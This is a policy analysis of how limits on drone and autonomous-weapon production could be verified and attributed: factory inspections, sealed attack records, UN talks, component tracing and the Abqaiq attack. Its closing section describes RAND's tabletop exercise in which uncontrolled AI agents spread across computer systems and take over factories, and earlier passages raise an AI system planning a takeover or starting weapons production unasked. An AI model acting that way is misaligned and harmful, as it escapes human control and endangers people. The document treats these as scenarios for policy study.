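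The American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence in 2006 and had issued more than 1.1 million by 2019. Civilian and military drones came to share parts, designs and tasks, since patrolling a border is much like patrolling a pipeline. By 2012 the export controls covered only 7 per cent of drone systems. Vaynman and Volpe found that every later proposal for new limits had failed, as their theory predicts. The war in Ukraine, where crews arm camera drones near the front, has since increased the overlap.

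The Pentagon approached car makers in 2026 about producing for the armed forces. If they made drones, two dead-zone technologies would be in the same factory. A car company already has robots, electric motors, batteries, electronics suppliers and people who can run a production line. No government would agree to ban all of that, so any rule would have to forbid particular products, and inspectors would have to visit the plant to see what it was making.

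Inspectors could often tell what a factory was making on the day they visited. A line making small quadcopters looks very different from one making car doors, and would have no use for most of a car plant's giant presses. It would be harder to tell whether the quadcopters were for farmers or soldiers, or what the line would make next month. American car makers needed months to refit their plants for tanks and aircraft parts in 1942. If a factory's robots could switch products as quickly as Mehr of Machina Labs says his can, it could pass an inspection in the morning and make forbidden products that afternoon.

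How often inspectors need to return depends on how fast a plant could make enough weapons for a serious breach. Suppose an agreement sets that threshold at 30,000 illicit drones. If a plant could make 1,000 a day, inspectors would have to visit at least once a month to catch the breach before it was complete. At 10,000 a day, they would have to visit every three days. Nuclear inspectors schedule visits similarly, based on how much material a bomb needs and how long it would take to make one. However, a country has only a few plants that handle such material, but may have hundreds that could make drones. Scher and Thiergart's proposed visits to military plants would not cover most of these potential drone plants.

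Even inspectors with sweeping powers have struggled to separate permitted from forbidden production. After the First World War, the Allies sent inspectors to Germany to enforce limits on arms manufacture. The country had about 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and commercial goods. The inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from machinery specially intended for war material, such as lathes for boring guns, but many machines could do either job. Rhein-Metall made artillery under cover of railway work. The German government also argued that it needed the factories to pay reparations. A modern robot arm is much more versatile than a gun lathe, which would make the distinction harder to draw. Germany accepted the inspections only because it had lost a war, and few governments would accept them now.

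Restricting the explosive charge may work better than restricting the aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe rate conventional explosives as easy to recognise when they have a military purpose, and a rule about drone warheads and fuzes would not affect most car companies. But armies are allowed to make explosives, and a munitions plant that fills artillery shells could probably fill drone warheads too. Inspectors would then have to look for forbidden warheads among millions of permitted ones.

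### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

The best precedent for inspecting a working weapons factory is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Their first stages looked alike from the outside, so a banned missile could have left the plant disguised as a permitted one.

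The treaty used portal monitoring, in which inspectors stay at a factory's exits and check what leaves. It let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk, around the clock, for up to 13 years. They did not enter the production halls. They could search vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile, and they could use an X-ray machine to examine part of a missile without opening its canister. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year. Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a plant in Utah that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile.

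This worked because the problem was narrow. Both sides knew which plant to monitor, a missile was too long to smuggle out in a small vehicle, and a few measurements could distinguish the two types. The Soviet Union could show it was complying without revealing how it built the SS-25.

Portal monitoring could work about as well for large drones. A Shahed is about 3.5 metres long, and a plant making 5,500 a month would send out about 180 a day, which a team with a scanner could count. Anduril's Fury would be easier still, since the Ohio plant would send out no more than three a week even at full planned output. Small quadcopters would be harder to monitor. Dozens fit in the back of a car, so inspectors would have to search every vehicle, and a courier could carry a few out in a rucksack. Portal monitoring also works only at sites inspectors know about, so it could not have covered the rented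 warehouse in Chelyabinsk.

The treaty later showed the same weakness on a larger scale. Vaynman and Volpe report that inspections ended after a set period because neither side wanted the other's inspectors near its remaining weapons indefinitely. The United States relied on its own intelligence when it accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

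### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

Chemical inspectors face a problem closer to the one drones pose, because almost everything they look for has a peaceful use. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and can be turned into mustard gas in a single step. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows such substances but bans making or keeping them for weapons, and it requires the types and quantities a plant handles to fit its stated purpose.

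Companies that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report it. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit plants to check these reports. A company can cover sensitive equipment if it offers the inspectors another way to answer their question. Vaynman and Volpe trace such protections to pressure from industry. Chemical firms had many trade secrets, while armies had less to hide because they used chemical weapons for very few purposes.

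The same kind of bookkeeping could work in a drone plant. A quadcopter needs four motors, so a factory that bought 400,000 motors in a year and sold 80,000 quadcopters would have 80,000 motors left, enough for another 20,000 drones. The owner would have to show inspectors that the leftover motors were in storage, scrapped or sold as spares. An automated factory would probably have detailed records of every part, though whoever controlled its software might be able to falsify them.

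The bookkeeping would be less useful once the drones had been sold, because a buyer can arm a finished quadcopter in minutes, whereas mustard gas is hard to recover from finished ink. Inspectors would need to follow large orders to the customer, visiting farms and delivery companies as well as factories.

Undeclared sites are another problem. The convention lets a member demand an inspection at short notice anywhere on another member's territory, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the chemical weapons it had declared, but the organisation's experts then spent years finding gaps in that declaration.

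The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, in 1989. Negotiators later spent years drafting rules for inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheating and expose biodefence work and business secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts both objections.

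Drone production is probably easier to verify than biological weapons production. A laboratory can grow a dangerous stock of bacteria from a single tube, whereas a drone army needs millions of motors, which inspectors can count. But governments would worry about exposing secrets if they let foreign inspectors into their electronics and car plants, and the same worry blocked inspections for biological weapons.

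### When the difference is software

A treaty might allow remotely controlled weapons and ban only autonomous ones. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann considered how to enforce such a rule in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on robotic weapons. They explain that a permitted weapon might already find targets, track them and rank them by importance, then wait for a person to approve the attack. Removing the need for approval could be as simple as changing a software setting. A less capable drone with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only a software update to become autonomous.

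In *Verification Is Possible*, a later article for Lawfare, Altmann (2024) gives two reasons why letting inspectors read the software would not work. Armed forces would consider it far too intrusive, and even if they agreed, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. He concludes that nobody can realistically confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself.

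The hardware offers some evidence. A drone without a processor that can analyse video cannot pick out targets by sight. But makers also fit such processors to help drones navigate through jamming, so as more drones carry them, finding one will be weaker evidence that a drone is built to pick out targets.

Gubrud and Altmann had more hope of detecting tests. They argued that a military would need extensive trials before it trusted a powerful autonomous weapon, and would struggle to hide large-scale trials. Test detection is the only one of their checks that could expose a forbidden weapon before anyone used it. It is weaker now than in 2013, because armies can test software in simulations or on drones that officially need a human order, and both sides in Ukraine can try out autonomous features in combat.

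### How sealed records would work

Gubrud and Altmann proposed verifying each attack because they could not verify the weapon. Their treaty would require an accountable person to choose every target and order every strike, and armed forces would keep records they could not later alter. Drawing on the history of arms control, Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that governments limit how others use a dead-zone technology instead of what they own.

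The scheme relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. It also relies on recorders that Gubrud and Altmann call "glass boxes", because their design would be public. An attack would go as follows:

1. The commander and the operator identify themselves to the control console, perhaps with physical keys that each must guard. One person may hold both roles.
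2. The console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and every command.
3. When the operator orders an attack, the console saves the section of the recording that leads up to and includes the order. The state keeps this record.
4. A glass box on the console stores a hash of the record and the exact time of the order. Together these form a "use of force identifier".
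5. The console sends the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon. That box has its own log of when the weapon fired, with a hash of the weapon's data.
6. Inspectors from an international organisation periodically download the identifiers and check that the boxes work.
7. If somebody later suspects that a weapon attacked by itself, the inspectors ask the state for the original record.

The inspectors already hold *H(r)*, the hash of the original record *r*. When the state hands over a record *r′*, they calculate *H(r′)* and compare it with *H(r)*. If the two differ, somebody has changed the record.

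They also compare the time of the order with the time of the shot. An order the console logged at 14:03:07 could have caused a shot at 14:03:09, but not one at 14:03:05. The identifier stored on the drone is evidence that the drone was in contact with that console.

The inspectors would learn almost nothing about the fighting until they asked for a record, and anyone who stole their database would get only meaningless codes. Altmann suggests they wait to request records until the information is no longer useful to an enemy, which usually takes some months and rarely much more than a year. They could investigate attacks chosen at random or ones that looked suspicious, for example because a reaction was too fast for a person or a swarm split into more independent groups than the available operators could direct.

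### Weapons that have never fired

A weapon that has never attacked has no attack records, so a million drones in a warehouse would have empty glass boxes whether they were remotely controlled or fully autonomous. Their owner could switch them to autonomous attack on the first day of a war. The scheme therefore cannot give warning of an arsenal before it is used. It might deter a government that expected to answer to inspectors afterwards, but not a group planning a coup or an AI system planning to take over, since neither would expect to face inspectors if it won.

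Inspectors could check at the factory gate that every armed drone left with a registration number and a working glass box recorder. Any drone found missing either would be evidence of a breach. Passing the check would show only that the plant was following the rules that day, since the owner could remove the boxes later or build other drones elsewhere.

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was true. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. In 2013 a video of an operator's hands was fairly good evidence, but software can now generate a convincing one. A state that prepared false recordings before an attack could seal them like real ones. Altmann wants researchers to systematically study methods of cheating, and says the general scheme still needs development and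 testing.

Even a genuine recording may show very little human control. An operator who approves twenty targets a minute because the software recommends them has technically given twenty orders. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a standard requiring the commander to judge each target without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if the information was inadequate. Recordings could help inspectors apply that standard, but the inspectors would still have to judge how carefully the commander had thought.

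The scheme was designed for reusable aircraft, but most drones in the war in Ukraine destroy themselves when they hit. Altmann proposes that a one-way drone send its data to the control station just before impact, and says the rules for such weapons have yet to be worked out. Jamming would often block that transmission, and a drone that then continued by itself would leave no proof that a person had approved the target.

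Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. That is plausible for a large aircraft that already records its missions. For a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once, even a cheap tamper-proof recorder would add noticeably to the price, and an army that used thousands of drones a day would have to manage a great many records.

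### Counting or banning armed drones

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would avoid the software problem, because inspectors would not need to determine whether a person or a machine chose the target. Gubrud and Altmann thought the ban would be straightforward to verify, since most such vehicles have no room for a crew. Altmann later added that inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and missile mounts under the wings.

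By 2024 Altmann thought it was too late to ban armed drones. Around 40 countries had them, about 30 were making or developing them, and none was likely to give them up soon. He considered a ban on autonomous weapons more realistic because armies did not yet depend on them, but warned that this opportunity might disappear within a few years. The visible features he listed, such as a bomb bay, are those of large aircraft. A quadcopter can carry a grenade tied to it without a bomb bay, and is a camera drone once the grenade is removed.

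Governments could instead limit the number of weapons. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, allowed each of the two Cold War alliances 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and inspectors visited bases to count them. Altmann wants states to exchange similar information about remotely controlled weapons, including photographs and sizes, and to allow inspectors into bases and observers at military exercises.

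Tanks stay in service for decades, so a count of them remains useful for a long time. But a country making small drones at Ukraine's rate of about 27,000 a day could exceed a limit of 100,000 within four days of the inspectors leaving. A limit on small drones would therefore have to apply to production capacity or the supply of motors, which would again mean inspecting civilian industry. Counting suits larger machines, such as Fury or armed ground vehicles, because they take longer to build and are harder to hide.

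### The UN talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). Governments have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, more recently in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS).

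The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, would have states refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. States could keep a few of these weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons, and sharing information about those reviews would be voluntary. The draft did not provide for international inspections.

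That clause would have been very hard to apply in a factory. It covered only weapons that could not be used lawfully, so a plant could have made millions of autonomous weapons as long as they had some lawful use. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone on a production line whether it will distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough to satisfy the law.

The group adopted a weakened final report on 4 September 2026. Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version dropped references to design and development, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and traceable. It also covers only humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, instead of all international law. A force built for a coup might therefore fall outside the text until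 the fighting amounted to a civil war.

It is unclear whether the manufacturing clause survived. When the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed the agreed elements at a preparatory meeting later that month, he mentioned the definition, human control, risk reduction and accountability, but not production or verification, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for any new restrictions.

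On the day of adoption, Turkey's delegate said that nothing in the report should limit legitimate industrial activity or require anyone to share source code, according to a United Nations transcript that was also generated automatically. Other governments don't have to accept this interpretation, but Turkey could use the consensus rule to block a later text that contradicted it.

The chair also explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A maker therefore cannot avoid the definition by calling autonomous attack a secondary feature. Relying on capability also makes verification harder, because inspectors, according to Altmann, cannot check it in advance.

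The review conference in November was supposed to decide the next step. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules. The conference agreed only to spend two more years working on a possible accord, with no commitment to make it binding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

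The experts may still recommend making the result a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, and by September 70 of the convention's own parties wanted to negotiate. Some campaigners may look for another forum, where a majority could write a treaty without Russia or the United States. That treaty would be easier to agree on but would not bind two of the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons in large numbers.

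A binding treaty might do some good even without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, though neither ban has a system for checking compliance. But Gubrud and Altmann also expect some autonomous weapons to be much more valuable in war than those weapons, and a government that feared losing to them would want better evidence of compliance than a rival's promise.

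## Which state or company made the weapons?

Investigators who cannot enter a factory may still learn about it from its weapons. Wreckage often has serial numbers and dates, and companies usually keep sales records. But investigators need to ask separately who made the parts, who assembled the weapon, who ordered it and who used it, because the answers may be four different countries.

Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Shahed-107, a drone Russia was using near the front, and published a list of its parts (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's intelligence reveals components of Russia's new Shahed UAV*, 2025). The engine was Chinese, the drone was Iranian and the user was Russia. The wreck did not show whether Russia had ordered the drone or Iran had sent it from its own stock. To find out, investigators would need a contract, a payment record or a person who knew about the deal.

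Governments need to know who sold the parts if they want to cut off supplies, and who assembles the weapons if they want to shut down production. A country deciding whether to strike back mainly needs to know who launched the weapon and on whose orders, which it cannot learn from a list of chip makers.

### How component tracing works

Component tracing means following the parts of a recovered weapon back through sellers to their maker and buyer. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, has done this in Ukraine since 2018. From Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 to April 2025, CAR sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests about parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons (Hayes, 2025, *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*). Its staff had recorded well over 12,000 parts.

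Investigators start at the wreck, where they photograph each part and record its brand, model, serial or batch number, and date code, which gives the approximate time of manufacture. They enter these records in a database to compare the parts with those from other weapons.

A weapon cannot have been finished before its newest part was made, so the date codes on its parts give the earliest possible date of assembly. In a Shahed-136 recovered on 22 April 2023, CAR found a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made between 9 and 15 January that year. The drone therefore could not have come from a stockpile that Iran built up in 2022. An old part is much less informative, since a factory can store chips for years.

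Next, investigators ask the manufacturer who bought that item or batch. The manufacturer usually names a distributor, the distributor names a customer, and so on until somebody has no records or does not answer. Gunaratne, Himmiche and colleagues (2020), in *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen*, traced German engines they had found in the wreckage of drones used by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Somebody had scratched the number off one engine, but the shipping papers for the consignment survived. The engines had left Germany in July 2015 and passed through Greece and Turkey to a logistics company in Tehran, which received them for another Iranian firm. The papers did not show how they then reached Yemen.

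Investigators can learn more by comparing many traces. A reseller that appears once may have been unlucky, but one that keeps appearing deserves attention. Hayes reports that many of CAR's traces of different parts from different makers led to a few large distributors. CAR also found a Japanese part in a Shahed-136 in Ukraine that came from the same batch as parts in drones that had attacked Saudi Arabia in 2019. The manufacturer had sent that batch to a company in Hong Kong in 2017. The match links the drones, although their makers might only have shared a supplier.

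Attempts to trace parts often fail. Makers of cheap electronics produce them in huge numbers without individual serial numbers, and cannot see who buys them online. Some of the parts CAR found were counterfeits. Investigators also cannot force anyone to reply. At the end of January 2020, Gunaratne and colleagues were still waiting for answers to 57 of 143 official letters.

### What the parts in Russian drones show

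CAR's most detailed sample covers 20 Shahed-136 drones and Russian versions of them, recovered between 2022 and 2024. Investigators could identify the brand of more than 1,400 parts, and all but 15 came from companies based in 13 countries other than Russia or Iran. This is good evidence of who supplied the parts but weak evidence of who assembled the drones, because anyone can buy the same chips.

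The few locally made parts can be more useful for identifying the assembler. In July 2023 Conflict Armament Research (CAR) named an Iranian company, Sarmad Electronic Sepahan, as the maker of two kinds of part found in Russia's drones. The company was not on any United Nations, European or American sanctions list. CAR had also suspected for some time that another Iranian company, Mado, made the engines, but the engines it had seen lacked unique markings. *New Evidence Confirms Identity of Iranian Drone Engine Maker*, also by CAR, presents the evidence that confirmed this. When Ukrainian troops found only Iranian parts in a Shahed-101, they had good reason to think that Russia had not started making that model itself (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine inspects Russia’s new Shahed-101*).

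Recent wreckage shows that foreign parts still reach Russian factories quickly. Ukrainska Pravda's *New foreign-made components discovered in Russian drones* (2026) reports that drones that attacked Ukraine in the spring of 2026 contained parts made in 2025 in Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the United States, Taiwan and Britain. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, has described Chinese circuit boards dated March 2026 in drones that Russia had already used (Korabelov.info's *Russian drones with "fresh" circuit boards*). TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified 5,816 foreign parts in 202 Russian weapons systems by early August.

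The parts that matter most for autonomous weapons are the processors, memory and sensors that let a drone analyse what it sees. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* counts 705 such parts from Russian uncrewed systems. American companies accounted for about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory, while China supplied less than 9 per cent of all the parts.

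A part's brand may be based in a different country from where the part was made or where Russia bought it. Many chip companies only design their products and pay factories elsewhere to make them. Vlasiuk complains of "eternal ping-pong" between Switzerland and Italy over one firm's parts, and the Swiss reply that they host only the headquarters. Trade data in CyNews' *Made in the EU, Dropped on Kyiv* shows that 178 companies, mostly in China and Hong Kong, sent Russia 672 shipments of European manufacturers' sanctioned parts between January 2024 and March 2025. CAR found no evidence that any manufacturer in its sample had sold such parts directly to Russia since the invasion, or had known beforehand that they would end up in weapons.

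None of these samples is random. CAR sees only some of the wreckage, in varying condition, and Ukrainian officials want tighter sanctions, so they have a reason to publicise Western parts. Tracing also works best on weapons with many imported parts. In a sample of 3,211 parts, Russian companies had made about 36 per cent of the parts from Russian missiles but only 7 per cent of those from Russian drones. A country that made its own motors and chips would leave far fewer sales records abroad.

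### The attack on Abqaiq

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's oil processing plant at Abqaiq and its Khurais oil field. Saudi oil production fell overnight from 9.8 million barrels a day to about 4.1 million. The Houthis, who had Iranian backing and were at war with Saudi Arabia, said they had carried out the attack with ten drones. The United States blamed Iran, and Saudi Arabia said the weapons were Iranian and had not come from Yemen. Iran denied any part in the attack.

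Gunaratne and colleagues, who monitored the United Nations arms embargo on Yemen, visited Saudi Arabia twice. They found that drones had hit Abqaiq at least 18 times within nine minutes and that four missiles had hit Khurais. Saudi officials said three more missiles had crashed in the desert. That made at least 25 weapons, more than twice as many as the Houthis had claimed.

The damage also showed that the weapons had approached from the north, north-west and north-east, whereas Yemen is to the south. An unnamed government told the panel that one drone's flight computer contained a waypoint about 200 kilometres north-west of Abqaiq, but the panel could not verify this. In a briefing that December, a United Nations official said the United States had supplied similar information.

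Drones and missiles can fly a curved route, so the panel also estimated how far they could go. It divided the fuel capacity by the rate at which the engine burned fuel, then multiplied the result by the speed:

- **Drone:** 25 litres at 8.2 litres an hour gives about three hours of flight. At 180 to 210 kilometres an hour, the range is 540 to 630 kilometres. A possible second tank holding 10 litres would raise this to between 760 and 900 kilometres.
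- **Missile:** 212 litres at 3.12 litres a minute gives about 68 minutes. At 735 kilometres an hour, the range is around 800 kilometres.

Houthi territory was about 1,000 kilometres from Khurais and 1,200 from Abqaiq, so neither weapon could have made the trip.

The drone's estimated range depends heavily on the size of its fuel tanks. One government told the panel that the drone carried 60 litres, which by the same formula would give a range of 1,300 to 1,500 kilometres, enough to reach Abqaiq from Yemen. The panel rejected the 60-litre figure because it did not think tanks that large would fit. The missile estimate is firmer because the panel inspected most of the missile in Saudi Arabia and measured the remaining tank on an identical missile that the US Navy seized at sea that November.

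The panel had poor access to the evidence. Saudi officials had taken the debris to Riyadh before the panel arrived, and it could not always tell whether an engine came from this attack or one in May. Saudi Arabia had also not granted the panel's repeated requests to examine items such as flight recorders and guidance systems.

The parts had links to many countries. The drones' engines were unlicensed copies of a British design, and some resembled both a Chinese model and one that Iran had exhibited. A Swedish company had sent an agency in India ignition coils from batches matching those in the drones. An Irish company had sold a batch of 500 carburettors in small lots to resellers across Europe and the United States, so nobody could tell which reseller had supplied the drone maker. The missiles' jet engines were copies of a Czech model and contained a few original Czech parts from engines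 sold to a company in Hong Kong in 2010 and 2011.

The panel concluded that the Houthis had not launched the attack, although the summary of its report more cautiously calls them "unlikely to be responsible". It thought it highly unlikely that they could have launched the weapons from a ship, another country or inside Saudi Arabia. It did not say who had launched them.

Other United Nations officials investigated where the weapons came from. They were monitoring the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, so their job was to look for illicit arms transfers, not to identify the attacker. In December 2019 they could not independently confirm that the missiles were Iranian (United Nations, 2019). Six months later, in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020), they assessed that the missiles and drones "and/or parts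 thereof" were of Iranian origin.

New tracing results helped change their assessment. A manufacturer said it had exported two of the missiles' fuel-pressure sensors to its distributor in Iran in March 2018. The missile seized at sea had a Farsi quality-control sticker, and its sections matched the wreckage so closely that the same producer had very probably made both. An ignition coil from the May attack had also gone to Iran. Iran replied that its government did not have to monitor the sensor. According to Crisis Group, Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, accused the United States of coercing the officials into relying on forged documents.

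| Question | What United Nations investigators found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the parts? | Companies in Sweden, Italy, Japan, Ireland, Czechia and elsewhere | Many trails ended with resellers |
| Who assembled the weapons? | The weapons or their parts were of Iranian origin | No factory named; some of the evidence is resemblance |
| Who ordered them? | No finding | No contracts or orders published |
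| Who launched them? | Not the Houthis; no finding on who did | Rough range estimates and an unverified waypoint |

Nine days after the attack, before any of this, the leaders of France, Germany and Britain declared that Iran "bears responsibility" and that no other explanation was plausible. Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, thanked them for recognising Iran's "sole responsibility". *The distinction in international law between “bearing responsibility” and “being responsible”*, by the international lawyer Talmon (2019), argues that Pompeo misread the phrase, which could cover anything from providing political guidance, money or weapons to carrying out the attack. Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, said the next day that the three leaders had chosen their words carefully.

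There is strong evidence that Iran made the weapons and that they did not fly from Houthi territory. The case that Iranian forces launched them relies more on ruling out alternatives, at least in what governments have published.

### When a state is responsible for a company

A government is not legally responsible for a weapon just because a factory in its country made it. The main rules are in the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under these articles, a state breaks international law when an action or omission counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations.

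A factory's conduct counts as the state's if the factory is an organ of the state, such as an army arsenal. State ownership of a company's shares is not enough. A private company's conduct counts if the company is using governmental powers given to it by law, as when a security firm runs a prison, but making drones for profit would not normally qualify. It also counts if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state can also become responsible by adopting the conduct as its own afterwards, as Iran did when it endorsed the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

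Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for its acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on abuses by the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States had paid, trained and armed. The court held that the abuses could not be attributed to the United States because it had not had "effective control" of the operations involved. It did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct in arming and training the rebels.

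In 1999 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a less demanding test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of war crimes. The test required only "overall control" of an organised armed group, meaning that the state supported the group and helped to plan or coordinate its military activity, even if it did not direct each operation. The International Court of Justice rejected this test for state responsibility in 2007, so a government suing another there would have to prove effective control.

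The choice of test would matter if a group like the Houthis attacked an oil plant with Iranian drones. The effective control test would require the victim to show that Iran had directed that particular attack. Under the overall control test, it might be enough to show that Iran had supplied the group and helped plan its wider campaign.

States have a separate duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to stop people on their territory from harming other states. The International Court of Justice applied this duty in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had badly damaged two British warships. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

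In 1862 a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the Alabama, for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. The American minister in London sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but it sailed before the government acted. It took on its guns in the Azores and captured or sank more than 60 vessels. In 1872 arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for failing to stop the Alabama and other Confederate ships.

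Suppose a private company's automated factory exports 50,000 attack drones to an armed group abroad, and the government neither ordered nor stopped the sale. The drones' attacks would not be acts of the state. The factory is not a state organ, the company has no governmental powers, and nobody in government gave it instructions. The sale would therefore fail the effective control test. It would also fail the overall control test, which was meant for organised armed groups and requires much more than permission to trade.

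The host government could still have breached its duty of due diligence, depending on whether it knew or should have known about the sale, whether it could have stopped it, and what it did to try. A foreign government could strengthen its case by handing over satellite images and invoices early, since the host government could not claim it didn't know. If the buyer was under a United Nations arms embargo, the host government would have a specific duty to prevent the sale. The same questions would apply if an AI system was running the plant.

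The government would have a better defence if the customer was a country at war instead of an armed group. Under a 1907 convention on neutrality, a neutral state need not stop private firms from exporting arms to either side, but a companion convention requires it to try to stop warships from being fitted out. Neither was written with drones in mind. Crates of quadcopters look more like ordinary arms exports, while a long-range drone that could fly to its target from the factory yard is closer to a warship like the Alabama.

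A government that breached its duty of due diligence would be responsible for its own failure, not for the attack, and the remedy might be small. In 2007, the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but had not committed it, and awarded no money.

### What automation changes

Automation would remove some of the best evidence about who made a weapon, since few employees would be left to talk or leak documents. A weapon's resemblance to known designs would also become weaker evidence. The officials who investigated the Abqaiq attack relied partly on similarities between the weapons' engines and engines that Iran had exhibited, which is reasonable when only a few factories can make such an engine. If anyone with a 3D printer could download an airframe's design, the airframe's shape would show only that its maker had the file.

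Weapon designs already spread from country to country. Lister reports in *The Iranian drones deployed by Russia in Ukraine* that Conflict Armament Research found the Shahed-136's engine was based on German technology that Iran had acquired illicitly almost 20 years earlier. Russia and the United States have since copied the whole drone.

A printed part has no serial number unless somebody adds one, but the printer may leave its own marks. In 2018 researchers at the University at Buffalo used tiny irregularities in printed objects to work out which of 14 printers had made each one, and were right more than 99 per cent of the time. Investigators would need to compare the part with samples from the suspect's printer, but the suspect could throw the printer away. A drone with printed parts would still need motors, cameras and chips from ordinary suppliers, so tracing would depend more on those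 components.

In some ways, an automated factory would create more evidence than a workshop. Its robots could log every operation, and its production software could link each drone's serial number to its parts, test results and customer. An investigator with those records could trace a wreck to its production date and the order it filled. However, outsiders would need a raid, a hacker or an insider to get the records, and would then have to show that the records were genuine.

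The drone's flight computer may also store a route, a software version or a digital signature, which is a code that only someone with the maker's secret key can produce. A valid signature is better evidence than a serial number, which anyone can stamp on metal, although someone may have stolen the key. A software version is much weaker evidence, since many small drones run free flight software that anyone can download.

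Whoever holds the wreckage also controls this digital evidence. At Abqaiq, the waypoint was among the most informative clues about the launch site, and the panel had to trust another government's account of it. Giving several independent laboratories a complete copy of the flight computer's memory would let them check each other's work.

Investigators would still have to watch for forgery. In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware containing false clues that pointed to North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A drone maker could plant a similar clue in thousands of drones with one software update, which would be much cheaper than replacing their chips with another country's.

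## Did people order the production, or did an AI system act alone?

Component tracing can lead investigators to a factory and its owner, but it cannot show whether a person decided to make the weapons or an AI system running the plant started production without asking anyone. Human approval can also be partial, but a government choosing a response would first want to know whether it was dealing with people at all.

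### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested how officials might cope with that uncertainty in four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues published the results that October. In each exercise, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest.

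In the first of the scenario's two turns, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. The briefing did not identify the attacker. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions as well as produce text. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

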